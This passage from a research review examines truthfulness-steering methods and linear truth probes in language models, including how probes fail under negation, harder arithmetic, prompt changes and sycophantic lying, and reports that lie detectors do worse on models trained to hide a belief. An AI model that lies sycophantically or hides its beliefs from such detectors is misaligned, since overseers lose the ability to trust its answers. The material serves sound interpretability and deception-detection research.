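| HaluEval | 36.7 / 33.9 | 25.8 / 16.1 | 36.8 / 33.9 |
| Natural Questions | 57.8 / 50.4 | 49.2 / 38.1 | 58.0 / 51.2 |
| TriviaQA | 64.0 / 55.4 | 58.6 / 46.9 | 64.9 / 56.5 |

Inference-time intervention lowered every score, including True, which fell by 5 to 11 points. The intervention apparently made the model write more false answers. Excessive caution can't fully explain the drop, because a model that declines to answer more often should score higher on True.

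Li and colleagues had found gains on two of these datasets, but they tested an older model on multiple-choice questions. Ranking a correct answer above one alternative is much easier than producing it, so those gains may not carry over to written answers. TruthFlow, the paper's own method, avoided the damage but raised the True score by less than one point on each dataset, compared with 12.5 points for the same model on TruthfulQA.

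### Repeat runs on TruthfulQA

Other groups often run TruthX as a baseline, and their results vary widely even on TruthfulQA. One example is *Two Birds with One Stone* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025), which presents a method called SPACE and was published at NeurIPS as *One SPACE to Rule Them All*. The table compares three sets of results, in per cent, for Llama-2-7B-Chat before and after TruthX.

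| Source | Judge for written answers | True*Info | MC1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Fine-tuned GPT-3 | 31.9 → 65.5 | 34.6 → 54.2 |
| *TruthFlow* | GPT-4 | 44.6 → 49.5 | 32.0 → 31.5 |
| Wang and colleagues (SPACE) | Fine-tuned Llama-2-7B | 57.6 → 63.6 | 33.9 → 50.2 |

The gain in True*Info was 34 points in the original paper but 5 or 6 in the other two. Much of the difference comes from the starting scores, which range from 31.9% to 57.6% for the same unmodified model. Different judges and prompts could explain that range. The SPACE paper also combines its own results with the best published ones, so its rows may not all come from the same set-up.

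The choice of judge cannot explain the disagreement on MC1, because MC1 depends only on the model's probabilities. Zhang and colleagues used a much stronger edit for multiple choice than for text generation, so a run that used the weaker edit for both would understate the gain. *Mitigating Large Language Model Hallucination with Faithful Finetuning* found that the published editor for the base Llama-2-7B model raised MC1 from 24.6% to 50.7%.

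The same run gave mixed results on FACTOR. TruthX raised accuracy on the Wikipedia examples from 58.65% to 62.26% but lowered it on the news examples from 72.20% to 63.70%. The paper suggests that TruthX may have overfitted to its training data. (The paper also lists scores for inference-time intervention, but they are identical to those in the TruthX paper, so they do not count as a second measurement.)

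On the newer Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Liao and colleagues found that TruthX raised True*Info from 62.0% to 64.9%, while inference-time intervention raised it to 69.0%. The gap may partly reflect how they rebuilt TruthX, since *TruthFlow* notes that Zhang and colleagues had not released their training code.

Inference-time intervention is just as inconsistent. In *TruthFlow*'s tests on six models with 7 to 13 billion parameters, the intervention raised True*Info by 1.4 points for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and 3.1 for Gemma-2-9B, but lowered it by up to 5.7 points for the other four.

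### A different edit for each question

TruthFlow and QRAE, a method from Liao and colleagues, both start from the idea that different questions need different corrections. To support this idea, *TruthFlow* plots the shift from a false answer to a true one for many questions in Llama-2-7B-Chat. The shifts have a rough common trend, but many point in other directions.

For each training question, TruthFlow computes a correction vector *d*, the average hidden state over the correct answer minus the average over an incorrect one. It then has to predict *d* for new questions, where no answers are available. It does this by flow matching, a technique that learns how to move from one set of points to another. If *h* is the hidden state at the question's last token, the straight path from *h* to *d* is

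z(t) = (1 − t)h + td, for t from 0 to 1

A neural network learns to predict the velocity, *d* − *h*, from a point on this path and the value of *t*. If *h* is (2, 1) and *d* is (0, 3), the halfway point is (1, 2) and the velocity is (−2, 2) everywhere on the path. For a new question, TruthFlow starts at *h* and follows the predicted velocities until it reaches an estimate of *d*.

TruthFlow then projects the estimate onto the roughly 10 to 20 main directions in which the training corrections vary. It adds the result to every token's hidden state at one middle layer. This raised True*Info by 1 to 15 points on the six models.

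The ablations raise doubts about the explanation. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the question-specific vector alone raised True*Info only from 47.97% to 48.18%, and adding the projection onto the main directions raised it to 61.15%. The vector alone helped Gemma-2-9B more, adding 6 of the total 15 points. A further test would be to apply the same projection to a single average vector, which would show how much the question-specific part contributes.

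QRAE chooses both the attention heads and the direction for each question. One small network predicts which heads best separate that question's true and false answers, relative to the spread within each group. Another adjusts each head's average direction. Liao and colleagues train it first to make true answers more likely than false ones, then to favour the answer that TruthfulQA marks as best.

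QRAE raised Llama-3-8B-Instruct's True*Info from 62.0% to 85.1% and its MC1 from 39.1% to 63.3%. QRAE's training goal closely matches what MC1 measures. Liao and colleagues also trained QRAE on each of three datasets and tested it on all three. The table shows the MC1 gains in percentage points.

| Trained on | TruthfulQA | Natural Questions | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 24.2 | 5.2 | 3.7 |
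| Natural Questions | 6.2 | 17.2 | 8.8 |
| TriviaQA | 7.6 | 6.7 | 14.5 |

All the gains are positive, so some of the benefit transfers between datasets. But training on TruthfulQA improved results on Natural Questions less than a third as much as training on Natural Questions did, so a lack of room for improvement doesn't explain the low transfer scores. Some of each in-domain gain could come from patterns of wording, since Liao and colleagues had GPT-4 write extra versions of the correct answers where a dataset supplied only one.

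### Effects on context and style

An edit that reduces factual errors may make a model worse at using a supplied text. Wang and colleagues tested this with PDTB, a collection of texts labelled with the relations between their parts, such as cause or contrast. The score is the product of accuracy on questions about the right relation, robustness to counterfactual questions, and consistency. It tests whether a model understands a text, so it measures contextual hallucination only indirectly.

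On PDTB, Llama-2-7B-Chat scored 17.4% without any edit, 14.8% with inference-time intervention and 5.8% with TruthX. Most of TruthX's loss came from the counterfactual questions, where the score fell from 27.1% to 9.6%. Fine-tuning showed the same trade-off. Training the model on TruthfulQA lowered its PDTB score to 12.7%, while training it on PDTB lowered its True*Info score from 57.6% to 46.1%.

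SPACE is designed to improve both truthfulness and PDTB performance. It trains probes for factual truth and for PDTB on every attention head and selects the heads that rank highly on both tasks. It then clusters the hidden states from each dataset and shifts the selected heads towards the region where the clusters overlap. This raised Llama-2-7B-Chat's PDTB score to 26.1% and its True*Info to 67.1%.

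Wang and colleagues also offer a proof that factual and faithful hidden states must overlap, but it assumes that any mixture of a factual state and a faithful one is both factual and faithful, which already implies the conclusion. The experiments are better evidence, but SPACE was trained on samples from the same two benchmarks it was tested on, so the experiments do not show whether it works elsewhere.

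In *StyliTruth*, Shen, Sun and colleagues (2026) studied the reverse problem, in which steering a model's style makes it less truthful. In Qwen-1.5-14B-Chat, some attention heads were sensitive to both style and truth, and the style and truth directions overlapped more in these heads than in others. This fits the signs that TruthX's direction includes tone as well as truth.

StyliTruth finds the main style directions in each shared head and removes them from the truth data before computing the truth directions. If style lies along (1, 0) and a truth difference is (0.6, 0.8), only (0, 0.8) remains. The method can then steer along both sets of directions without one edit cancelling the other.

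When StyliTruth steered the model towards the style of *Dream of the Red Chamber*, a classic Chinese novel, 50% of the model's answers to a Chinese version of TruthfulQA were both true and informative, compared with 31% for DRESS, an earlier style-steering method. StyliTruth scored 68% without any style or truth directions, so it recovered only part of the loss from style steering. For Shakespearean English, StyliTruth scored 39% and DRESS 33%. The main scores are all multiples of 1/72, which suggests that there were 72 test questions and that the Shakespearean scores differ by only four answers.

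### Side effects and fixed settings

Most papers tune an edit's strength on questions like those in the test, but users cannot retune the edited model for every prompt. *FaithSteer-BENCH (2026)* therefore tests steering methods at one fixed setting. It measures how well they control the model in normal conditions, preserve its general ability and work under stress, and finds that they are often less reliable than standard evaluations suggest.

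*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models (2026)* reviews earlier work that found similar problems. Steering often transfers poorly even to slightly reworded prompts, and for some inputs it shifts the model's behavior in the wrong direction. Strong steering also makes written answers worse. Moderate steering, however, lowered MMLU scores by only a couple of points in one earlier study, a smaller drop than A-LQR's edits caused in the two Qwen models.

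Some transfer results are more encouraging. *How Far Can You Steer? (2026)* took vectors meant to increase or reduce hallucination and tested them on 150 TruthfulQA questions that had not been used to find the vectors or choose their settings. Seven of eight combinations of model and steering direction had the intended effect, with confidence intervals that excluded zero. This shows that a direction found on other data can affect answers about misconceptions, but not that a direction found on TruthfulQA helps with other facts.

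### Is TruthfulQA still a useful yardstick?

TruthfulQA's questions and reference answers have been public since 2021, so newer models have probably seen many of them in training. A direction found from those answers could then partly separate familiar text from unfamiliar text. TruthFlow, SPACE and QRAE all still report scores on the longer answer lists, so the two-option version has not solved the problem of answers that can be guessed from their wording.

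Papers use different judges to score written answers. *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models (2026)* fine-tuned two judges from GPT-4.1 nano, one for truth and one for informativeness. It also used only a tenth of TruthfulQA and tested on half of that, about 40 questions, so a single answer changes the score by roughly 2.5 points.

The unmodified Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored 48.0% on True*Info in *TruthFlow* and 62.0% in Liao and colleagues' paper, a gap larger than the gains from most of the methods. Methods compared within one paper share a judge, which avoids this problem, but the choice of judge can still change their ranking. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, GPT-4 rated 59.4% of TruthFlow's answers as true and 56.2% of TruthX's. On BLEURT, a model that measures whether an answer is closer to the correct or incorrect references, TruthX scored 58.4% and TruthFlow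 58.0%.

Li and colleagues chose TruthfulQA to study one aspect of truthfulness, avoiding common misconceptions. Its narrow scope is acceptable for that purpose, but they stressed that it does not cover every meaning of "truth". They thought the most important next step was to test on other datasets, ideally in realistic conversations.

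## Does a truth probe work on statements unlike those it was trained on?

A truth probe is useful only if it works on statements that nobody has labelled. Marks and Tegmark's probes, trained on number comparisons, also worked on Spanish translations. Other probes have failed after changes much smaller than a new topic, in one case after researchers added only the word "not".

### Negated sentences

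In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) rebuilt SAPLMA, Azaria and Mitchell's neural-network classifier, for LLaMA 30b. This 2023 model has 33 billion parameters and 60 layers. They trained the classifier on statements without negation and tested it on negated ones, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". About half of the negated statements were true. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

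| Test statements | Training statements | Layer 52 | Layer 56 | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific facts | Other topics | 81.0 | 82.1 | 82.6 |
| Negated facts | Other topics | 37.3 | 37.3 | 40.8 |
| Negated facts | All topics, plus negated company statements | 60.1 | 56.8 | 52.6 |
| Companies | Other topics | 74.2 | 76.6 | 72.2 |
| Negated company statements | Other topics | 43.1 | 46.0 | 55.5 |
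| Negated company statements | All topics, plus negated facts | 59.6 | 62.9 | 56.7 |

An accuracy of 37% is worse than guessing, and reversing every verdict would raise it to 63%. The classifier had therefore found a real pattern, but one that tends to reverse when a sentence contains "not". Adding the original facts and some negated sentences on another topic to the training data raised accuracy to only slightly above chance. Levinstein and Herrmann concluded that the classifier had learned something that correlates with truth in the training data but isn't truth. They expected more negated examples to help, but worried that another new kind of sentence would then cause the same failure.

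In 2024, Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler, in *Truth is Universal*, explained the reversal with two directions instead of one. In their account, the hidden state of a statement is roughly

h = μ + τ·t_G + τ·p·t_P

- **μ** is the average hidden state for the topic.
- **τ** is 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one.
- **p** is 1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one.
- **t_G** is the general truth direction, which works the same way with or without "not".
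- **t_P** is the polarity-dependent direction, which flips when the statement contains "not".

Suppose μ is zero, t_G is (1, 0) and t_P is (0, 1.5). The mass-mean direction for affirmative statements alone is then (2, 3), because both entries differ between true and false statements. Adding negated statements to the training data cancels the second entry and gives (2, 0).

| Statement | Hidden state | Score along (2, 3) | Score along (2, 0) |
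|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France (true) | (1, 1.5) | 6.5 | 2 |
| Paris is in Japan (false) | (−1, −1.5) | −6.5 | −2 |
| Paris is not in Japan (true) | (1, −1.5) | −2.5 | 2 |
| Paris is not in France (false) | (−1, 1.5) | 2.5 | −2 |

The direction from affirmative statements gets both negated statements wrong, but only because t_P is longer than t_G. If t_P were (0, 0.5), the affirmative direction would be (2, 1), and "Paris is not in Japan" would score 1.5, which is correct. If t_P and t_G had equal length, every negated statement would score zero, and the probe could not tell the true ones from the false ones.

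Bürger and colleagues found this pattern in four models with 7 to 13 billion parameters, from the Llama and Gemma families. Their classifier, TTPD, estimates both directions from simple labelled statements and tells true statements of this kind from false ones with 94% accuracy. They also tested it on 52 scenarios in which Llama-3-8B-Instruct itself writes a lie after some earlier conversation. *Truth is Universal* reports that TTPD was 95% accurate on these scenarios, compared with 79% for logistic regression and 73% for contrast-consistent search.

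A forum reader asked whether t_G might be a combination of narrower features and so could fail on, for example, French text. Bürger replied that nobody could rule this out without testing every possible change, but said t_G had worked on new topics, new kinds of statement and different final punctuation.

### Why the layer matters

Poulis and colleagues tracked the two directions across all 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. At each layer, they trained a probe on simple statements about cities and tested it on the negated versions. In layers 4 to 10, the AUROC was close to zero, so the probe ranked nearly every false negated statement above nearly every true one. In the middle layers, the same kind of probe separated true negated statements from false ones well.

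The relative strength of the two directions changes at about the same point. At layer 7, t_P accounts for about 38% of the variation related to truth and t_G for 10%. At layer 12 each accounts for about 33%, and by layer 16 t_G accounts for more than t_P, whose share is shrinking. These layers correspond, in order, to the three cases in the worked example, where the probe goes from reversed to correct. Bürger and colleagues had also analysed layer 12, in earlier models. Poulis and colleagues therefore think the two-dimensional pattern is a stage in the model's processing, and that a probe in a later layer needs only one direction for simple facts.

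The choice of layer also affects another explanation of the negation failure. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue that probes fail on negations because the model is weak, and that a better model would need no special probe. They trained probes on affirmative statements about six topics and tested them on negations of those statements. The probes failed on all six topics with Llama-2-7B, but succeeded on four with Llama-2-13B and Llama-3.1-8B, on five with Llama-3.1-70B, and on all six with the version of that model trained to follow instructions.

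"Success" here means only an AUROC above 0.5, the score expected from guessing. Bao and colleagues used a single layer for each model, layers 12 and 13 for the two versions of Llama-3.1-8B. Poulis and colleagues found the two directions equally strong at about that depth, so a later layer might have given this model a better score. If so, the trend across models could partly reflect how much of its processing each model had done by the chosen layer.

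Depth can't be the whole explanation, because Levinstein and Herrmann used some of the last layers of LLaMA 30b and still got reversed answers. Their model was older, and SAPLMA is a nonlinear classifier. Either difference could matter.

### From facts to counting and arithmetic

Negation changes a sentence without making it much harder to check. Poulis and colleagues also varied the difficulty, using nine tasks in three groups:

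| Group | What the model has to do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Facts | Recall one fact | The city of Paris is in France. |
| Facts | Recall one fact and apply "not" | The city of Paris is not in Australia. |
| Facts | Recall two facts joined by "and" | Paris is in France and Dortmund is in Germany. |
| Counting | Count among two cities | Exactly 2 of these are in France: Paris, Marseille. |
| Counting | Count among five cities | Exactly 2 of these five are in Germany. |
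| Counting | Make two counts among six cities | Exactly 2 are in Germany and 1 in Greece. |
| Arithmetic | One operation | 37 + 15 = 52 |
| Arithmetic | Two operations | (37 + 15) − 4 = 48 |
| Arithmetic | Three operations | (37 + 15)/(12 − 8) = 13 |

Each task had between 1,000 and 2,000 statements, half of them true. The false equations were off by at most 10, so a probe could not succeed by detecting absurd numbers. Besides Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the researchers tested Llama-3.2-3B and Gemma-2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters, all trained to follow instructions.

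At layer 25 of the 8-billion-parameter Llama, a probe trained on single facts also worked on negated facts, pairs of facts and the two-city count, but it did much worse on the longer lists. A probe trained on the two-city count reached an AUROC of only 0.57 on five-city statements, while one trained on five-city statements reached 0.82. The hidden states therefore contain a fair amount of information about whether a five-city statement is true, but it lies along a different direction from the one the two-city probe learned.

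The weakness appears with lists of three cities and is only slightly worse with four or five. Two cities require no real counting, so the weakness probably begins when the model has to keep a running total.

Performance declines similarly in arithmetic. A probe trained on one-operation equations did well on new equations of that type, but much worse on equations with two operations and worse still on those with three. A probe trained on two operations had an AUROC below 0.65 on three. But the one-operation probe separated true from false statements about cities, with an average AUROC of 0.96 across the three fact tasks. One-operation equations apparently share much of their truth direction with facts about cities, but not with harder equations.

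The model may not have computed the answer to the hardest equations by the final token, in which case no probe could find it there. Poulis and colleagues did not compare the probes with the models' own answers, so their results don't show whether the truth value is missing or stored in another form. They also note that harder statements are longer, which could itself affect the probes. The same boundary appeared in all four models, but none has more than 9 billion parameters.

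In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) also found that probes transferred poorly between arithmetic and other types of task. They recorded hidden states while Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B wrote out their reasoning on 25 tasks. They then inserted each state into a run where the model had to answer immediately, and labelled the state by whether the answer was correct. In Llama, a probe for this label had an average AUROC of 0.84 within a task, 0.71 on other tasks of the same type and 0.65 on tasks of a different type. Between arithmetic and the other types, it was only 0.55 to 0.63. The label measures whether a state helps to solve a problem, which is related to truth but not the same.

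### The wording around the statement

Researchers usually train truth probes on bare sentences. Poulis and colleagues also put each statement in a prompt that first asked "Is the following correct?" and ended with "Answer:". For the three fact tasks, the truth directions found with this prompt were nearly perpendicular to those found with bare sentences. At some layers, probes trained on bare facts or bare negations did far worse on the same statements inside the prompt. The one-operation arithmetic probes lost some accuracy, but less.

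Several wordings of the question gave similar directions, and some transfer results improved. The two-operation arithmetic probe, which had done poorly on facts about cities, now reached 0.96 on them. In the Gemma models, transfer improved mainly from counting to facts. Probes trained on easy tasks still failed on hard ones.

In control prompts, replacing the final colon with a full stop changed little. Putting the meaningless words "Green table running bright" before the statement, while keeping "Answer:" after it, moved the direction less than a real question did and did not improve transfer. Asking the question without "Answer:" gave nearly the same direction as the bare sentence. The full effect therefore seems to require both a question about correctness and a cue to answer it.

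So a detector trained on bare sentences could fail in a chat where the model is about to give a verdict. Text before a statement can also affect the detector. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (2024) finds that probes respond to relevant premises placed before a statement, as they should, but also to irrelevant information.

Bao and colleagues put five worked examples before each multiple-choice question they gave Llama-3.1-8B. Making three of the five answers wrong barely changed the probes' scores. The probes mostly responded to the final answer, not to the errors before it.

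### Evidence for separate directions

Some researchers have concluded that a model has several truth directions, each for a different kind of task. *Correctness Is a Direction* (Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 study by Orgad and colleagues in which probes transferred between similar tasks, such as two forms of fact retrieval, but failed between tasks that need different skills. Also in 2025, Azizian and colleagues found that the directions for different tasks were nearly at right angles. Haller and colleagues altered the statements and, according to Poulis and colleagues, found truth probes more fragile than earlier work had suggested.

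Armstrong and colleagues computed a separate truth direction for each of three question sets in five models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. The sets were the school science questions in ARC-Challenge, biology questions from MMLU, and TruthfulQA. For each of 50 questions per set, they subtracted the average hidden state of the wrong answers from that of the right answer, then averaged the differences. No pair of directions had a cosine similarity above 0.31, and most pairs were below 0.17, where 0 means a right angle.

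They then used the ARC direction to choose answers on other tests. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, compared with choosing the answer the model assigns the highest probability.

| Test | Qwen-2.5-1.5B | Gemma-2-2B | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | +24.3 | +20.3 | +6.3 |
| MMLU biology | +20.4 | +19.7 | +5.0 |
| MMLU chemistry | +4.9 | +8.4 | −4.4 |
| MMLU world history | +13.5 | +22.4 | +6.8 |
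| HellaSwag | −11.0 | −16.7 | −26.7 |
| TruthfulQA | +4.8 | +12.9 | +8.6 |
| TruthfulQA, with its own direction | +41.5 | +38.1 | +44.9 |

The direction for science questions helped even with world history, but it helped much less on TruthfulQA than TruthfulQA's own direction did. (In HellaSwag, the model picks the most plausible ending of a passage, so the losses there are weak evidence about truth.) Armstrong and colleagues conclude that factual correctness and the kind of truthfulness that TruthfulQA measures occupy separate parts of the hidden-state space.

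The biology results weaken this argument. In the Qwen model, the ARC and biology directions have a cosine similarity below 0.16, yet the ARC direction raised biology accuracy by 20 points. Evidently, two directions can be nearly perpendicular and still sort the same answers.

The TruthfulQA result may also have arisen partly because the benchmark's wrong answers have a recognisable style. TruthfulQA's own direction chose the right answer 72% to 81% of the time, about as often as the decision tree that answers TruthfulQA without seeing the questions.

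A truth direction can also fail to transfer when the answer format changes. When Armstrong and colleagues used the ARC direction to choose among five answers that a model had written to each TriviaQA question, accuracy fell from 36.0% to 35.3%. Perfect choices would have given 46.7%. They attribute the failure to the TriviaQA answers being longer and less regular than the short, fixed-layout answers used to find the direction.

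### Evidence for a shared direction

Most of the opposing evidence comes from probes trained on more varied data. In 2024, Liu, Chen and colleagues trained a single linear probe on more than 40 datasets (*On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*). This probe also worked on new tasks, whereas probes trained on one dataset lost about 25% of their accuracy on other datasets. The variety of datasets mattered more than the number of examples. In a narrow dataset, many features besides truth can separate true statements from false ones, and each added dataset rules some of them out.

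Bao and colleagues trained probes for Llama-3.1-8B on much simpler data, affirmative and negated statements about the same six topics. The probes scored above chance on sentences joined by "and" or "or", on MMLU and on TriviaQA, though they were weaker with "or" on three of the six topics. On MMLU, they generally had a higher AUROC than probes trained on other MMLU questions, so clean training examples may be more useful than examples from the benchmark being tested.

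The same probes also worked on questions about a supplied passage and on summaries of news articles. This suggests that a probe trained on factual errors can detect some contextual hallucinations.

As a practical test, Bao and colleagues sampled 20 answers to each TriviaQA question, and 55.3% of the answers were correct. The probe accepted 80.3% of the answers, and 64.1% of those were correct. These figures imply that it rejected about 35% of the wrong answers and only 7% of the right ones, so the signal partly carries over to answers that the model wrote itself.

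### Five kinds of truth and two kinds of lying

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues argue in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* that both camps are partly right, because a model has some directions that work for every kind of truth, some that work for only one, and many in between. Most of their experiments use Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, a much larger model than those in the studies of separate directions.

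They collected true and false statements of five kinds:

- **Definitional:** a triangle has three sides.
- **Empirical:** water boils at 100°C at sea level.
- **Logical:** if A implies B and B implies C, then A implies C.
- **Fictional:** Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor.
- **Ethical:** a verdict on whether a described action is wrong.

Google's Gemini 3 Pro wrote most of the statements in pairs, and the researchers filtered them by hand. They took the ethical examples from an existing dataset. A logistic-regression probe trained on any one of the five kinds of statement had an AUROC above 0.95 on new statements of that kind and also did well on the other four. For instance, a probe trained on definitions reached 0.99 on empirical facts.

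The results were very different for sycophantic lying, in which a model changes its answer to agree with the user. Ying and colleagues asked the model science and mathematics questions from MMLU, then repeated each question with a biography of an expert who favoured a particular answer. If the model switched to that answer, they counted the new answer as a lie. The honest examples used the same biography and question, but the expert favoured the answer the model had originally given.

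Probes trained on the five kinds of truth had an AUROC of about 0.55 here, little better than chance. The result was much the same when the researchers kept only questions that the model had first answered correctly. Every sycophantic answer to those questions was false and every honest one true, so a probe for factual truth should have separated them even if the model had changed its mind in deferring to an expert and wasn't lying.

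Another test reversed the usual link between truth and honesty by telling the model to pretend to be a dishonest person. A true statement then went against the user's instructions and counted as a lie. With these labels, a probe that tracked literal truth would score close to 0, and one that tracked obedience to the prompt would score close to 1. The probes again scored about 0.55, so the instruction seems to have disrupted the pattern they used. A probe trained on these reversed examples had an AUROC of about 0.28 on the ordinary statements.

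Training one probe on all the datasets together raised performance to roughly the level of the best specialised probe on each. The general direction cannot represent literal truth, though, because to score well on all the data, the probe has to rank true statements above false ones in ordinary prompts and below them in the dishonest-person prompt. It must use something that flips with the instructions, much as t_P flips with "not".

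The training that turns a base model into a chat model may cause some of the probes' failure on sycophancy. Probes trained on other kinds of truth scored 0.74 on sycophantic lying in the base versions of Llama-70B and Llama-8B, but only 0.62 and 0.59 in the chat versions. Ying and colleagues suggest that this difference could help explain why chat models are more sycophantic, but they did not test whether one causes the other. In the Qwen models, the difference appeared only when the probe's weights were restricted more strongly.

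### When do two directions agree?

The hidden states in this study varied mainly along fewer than 200 of their 8,192 dimensions, so two probes can have very different weights on the other dimensions and still give almost the same scores. Claims that truth directions are separate often rely on the ordinary cosine, which treats all dimensions as equally important and can therefore make such probes look more different than their scores are.

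Ying and colleagues therefore used the Mahalanobis cosine similarity. For probes with weight vectors a and b it is

cos_Σ(a, b) = aᵀΣb ÷ √(aᵀΣa × bᵀΣb)

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the hidden states in the test data. Suppose a is (1, 5) and b is (1, −5). The ordinary cosine is (1 − 25)/26, or −0.92, so the probes seem to be nearly opposite. Now suppose the first entry of the hidden state has a variance of 4, the second has a variance of 0.01, and the two are uncorrelated. The numerator becomes 4 − 0.25 = 3.75 and the denominator 4 + 0.25 = 4.25, which gives 0.88. The probes disagree only about an entry that hardly varies.

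Across all pairs of datasets, the Mahalanobis cosine predicted probes' transfer scores with an R² of 0.98, compared with 0.56 for the ordinary cosine. (R² is the share of the variation in transfer scores that a straight-line fit explains.) Azizian and colleagues had reported a correlation of 0.59 between the ordinary cosine and transfer.

The near-perfect fit is less surprising than it looks, because the formula is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. If one probe was trained on that kind of data and classifies it almost perfectly, any probe whose scores closely follow it must classify the data well too. The measure also requires labels from the new domain to train the second probe, so users cannot use it to tell in advance that a detector will fail there. The formula does show why nearly right angles between probe directions are poor evidence for separate notions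 of truth, and it would explain how Armstrong and colleagues' ARC direction could help with biology.

### Do general directions change answers?

To find both general and narrow directions, Ying and colleagues trained a probe on all the datasets, removed its direction from the hidden states and trained another on what was left. The first five directions found this way all worked across the datasets. After removing these and others shared by several datasets, they could still train probes that worked on one kind of truth but were near chance on most others. The researchers acknowledge that generated statements can introduce misleading patterns, so some of these narrow directions may reflect Gemini's writing habits.

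They then steered Llama-3.1-8B on 1,024 factual questions by adding one direction at a time to the output of a feed-forward module. For each question, they measured the log probability of the correct answer minus that of a wrong answer of the same type, such as another person's name. Directions specific to one domain raised this difference by 0.05 on average, which increased the odds of the correct answer over the wrong one by about 5%. The general direction lowered the difference by 0.07, which reduced those odds by about 7%.

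The effects were smallest when the model initially favoured the wrong answer, which is when a correction would be most useful. The harm from the general direction may come from the sycophancy data used to find it, since the sycophancy direction alone did even more harm. A general direction found only from factual datasets might have done better.

Mehrafarin and Konstas found a much larger gap between specific and general directions. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy rose from 46% to 85% when they turned one hidden state towards a direction made for the individual question, and stayed at 46% when they used the average direction for the whole task. But they made each question's direction from hidden states that they already knew would lead to the right answer, so the direction may contain much of the answer itself.

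### How far does the spectrum reconcile the two camps?

Ying and colleagues show that a probe's failure to transfer between two datasets does not rule out a direction that works for both. But finding such a direction does not show that the model represents truth the same way in both. Suppose true and false facts lie at (1, 0) and (−1, 0), while honest and sycophantic answers lie at (0, 1) and (0, −1). A probe trained on the facts gives every answer in the second group a score of zero. The direction (1, 1) separates true from false facts and honest from sycophantic answers, even though the two distinctions have nothing in common. Ying and colleagues suggest that their general direction may be a sum of narrower ones like this, which would also explain why it steers the model so poorly.

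Transfer without joint training is therefore better evidence that a model represents truth similarly across different kinds of statement. By that standard, plain statements about definitions, facts, logic and fiction have much in common, at least in a 70-billion-parameter model. Liu and colleagues' success on new tasks also supports this. Sycophantic answers have much less in common with these plain statements, and in smaller models so do statements that require counting or several steps of arithmetic.

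Users of a general probe would still need labelled examples of each new kind of falsehood to know whether the probe works on it. Anthropic cites an earlier benchmark, Liars' Bench, on which detectors failed to generalize across types of lie. Anthropic also suggests that detectors may learn the wrong features when the lies they are trained on were not written by the model being tested.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested four lie detectors on 31 open-weight models with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters. When a prompt told the model to lie, all four worked better on more capable models. But the detectors that used hidden states or output probabilities did much worse on models trained to hide a belief.

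## Does a truth probe measure truth, belief or something that goes with them?

A probe that separates true statements from false ones may be detecting something other than truth. The true statements in a training set are usually also ones that the model believes, that most people accept and that often appear in text. A probe could score well by detecting any of these properties. To find out which property it detects, researchers need to test it on false statements that have the property or true statements that lack it.

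| What the probe might detect | A case in which it differs from truth |
|---|---|
| The model's belief | A false claim that the model learned as a fact |
| Common opinion | A popular misconception |
| Likely wording | A prompt that makes a false answer more probable |
| A character's beliefs | A model playing a flat-earther |
| What the user expects | A user who hints at a wrong answer |
| The answer the model is about to give | An order to label true statements false |

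### What would make a hidden state a belief?

Levinstein and Herrmann argue that accuracy alone cannot show that a probe has found a belief. To train and test a probe, researchers need statements that the model probably knows and whose truth nobody disputes. This excludes claims such as "We are morally responsible for our choices". The remaining statements tend to be easy to verify online, common in textbooks and accepted by scientists. On such a dataset, a probe for "true and easily verified online" would score as well as a probe for truth. Researchers can add examples that separate truth from some of these properties, but they cannot do so for all of them and still be sure of their labels. If some labels are wrong, a probe for common opinion could outscore a probe for truth.

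Their second argument uses an analogy. If your uncle's stock tips are always wrong, you can forecast the market well by reversing them, but your forecasts don't show what he believes, and he doesn't use them when he buys shares. Similarly, researchers fit a probe to make its output accurate, but the language model may not use that output. Levinstein and Herrmann therefore adopt three conditions from a 2023 paper by Harding. A pattern represents truth only if it carries information about truth, the model uses it for its task, and it can be wrong. Accuracy on a test set is evidence only about the first condition.

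Logical consistency does not single out truth either, as the proof about contrast-consistent search showed. Levinstein and Herrmann note that a probe for "true and commonly believed", for example, can be as consistent as a probe for truth. When they rebuilt contrast-consistent search for LLaMA 30b, using pairs of statements and their negations, the loss was close to zero, but accuracy was only 50% to 57%. At the last layer, the average score was 0.968 for affirmative sentences and 0.035 for negated ones, so the probe had mainly learned to detect negation.

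These failures do not show that models lack beliefs. Some critics argue that a system trained only to predict the next token cannot have any. Levinstein and Herrmann reply that an investor who cares only about profit still needs beliefs about companies, and that tracking the truth may help a model predict text. They consider it largely an empirical question whether a model does track the truth.

The same two researchers later proposed four criteria for a belief-like representation. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, treat each one as a matter of degree:

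- **Accuracy:** it is mostly right about things the model should know.
- **Coherence:** it is logically consistent, and rewording a sentence does not change it.
- **Uniformity:** the same method of decoding works across subjects.
- **Use:** the model relies on it when choosing its output.

They illustrate use with a model that has to recommend something to carry in the rain. An experimenter pushes the hidden state for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsehood. If the model then recommends a newspaper instead of an umbrella, it was probably using that representation. Use is hard to test because it depends on what the model is trying to do. A model that aims to deceive would also benefit from accurate beliefs, but it would use them to make its output less truthful.

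Truth directions only partly meet these criteria. They are accurate on simple facts, but negation is a problem for coherence, and counting and sycophancy are problems for uniformity. The best evidence that models use them comes from tasks where the model only has to write TRUE or FALSE.

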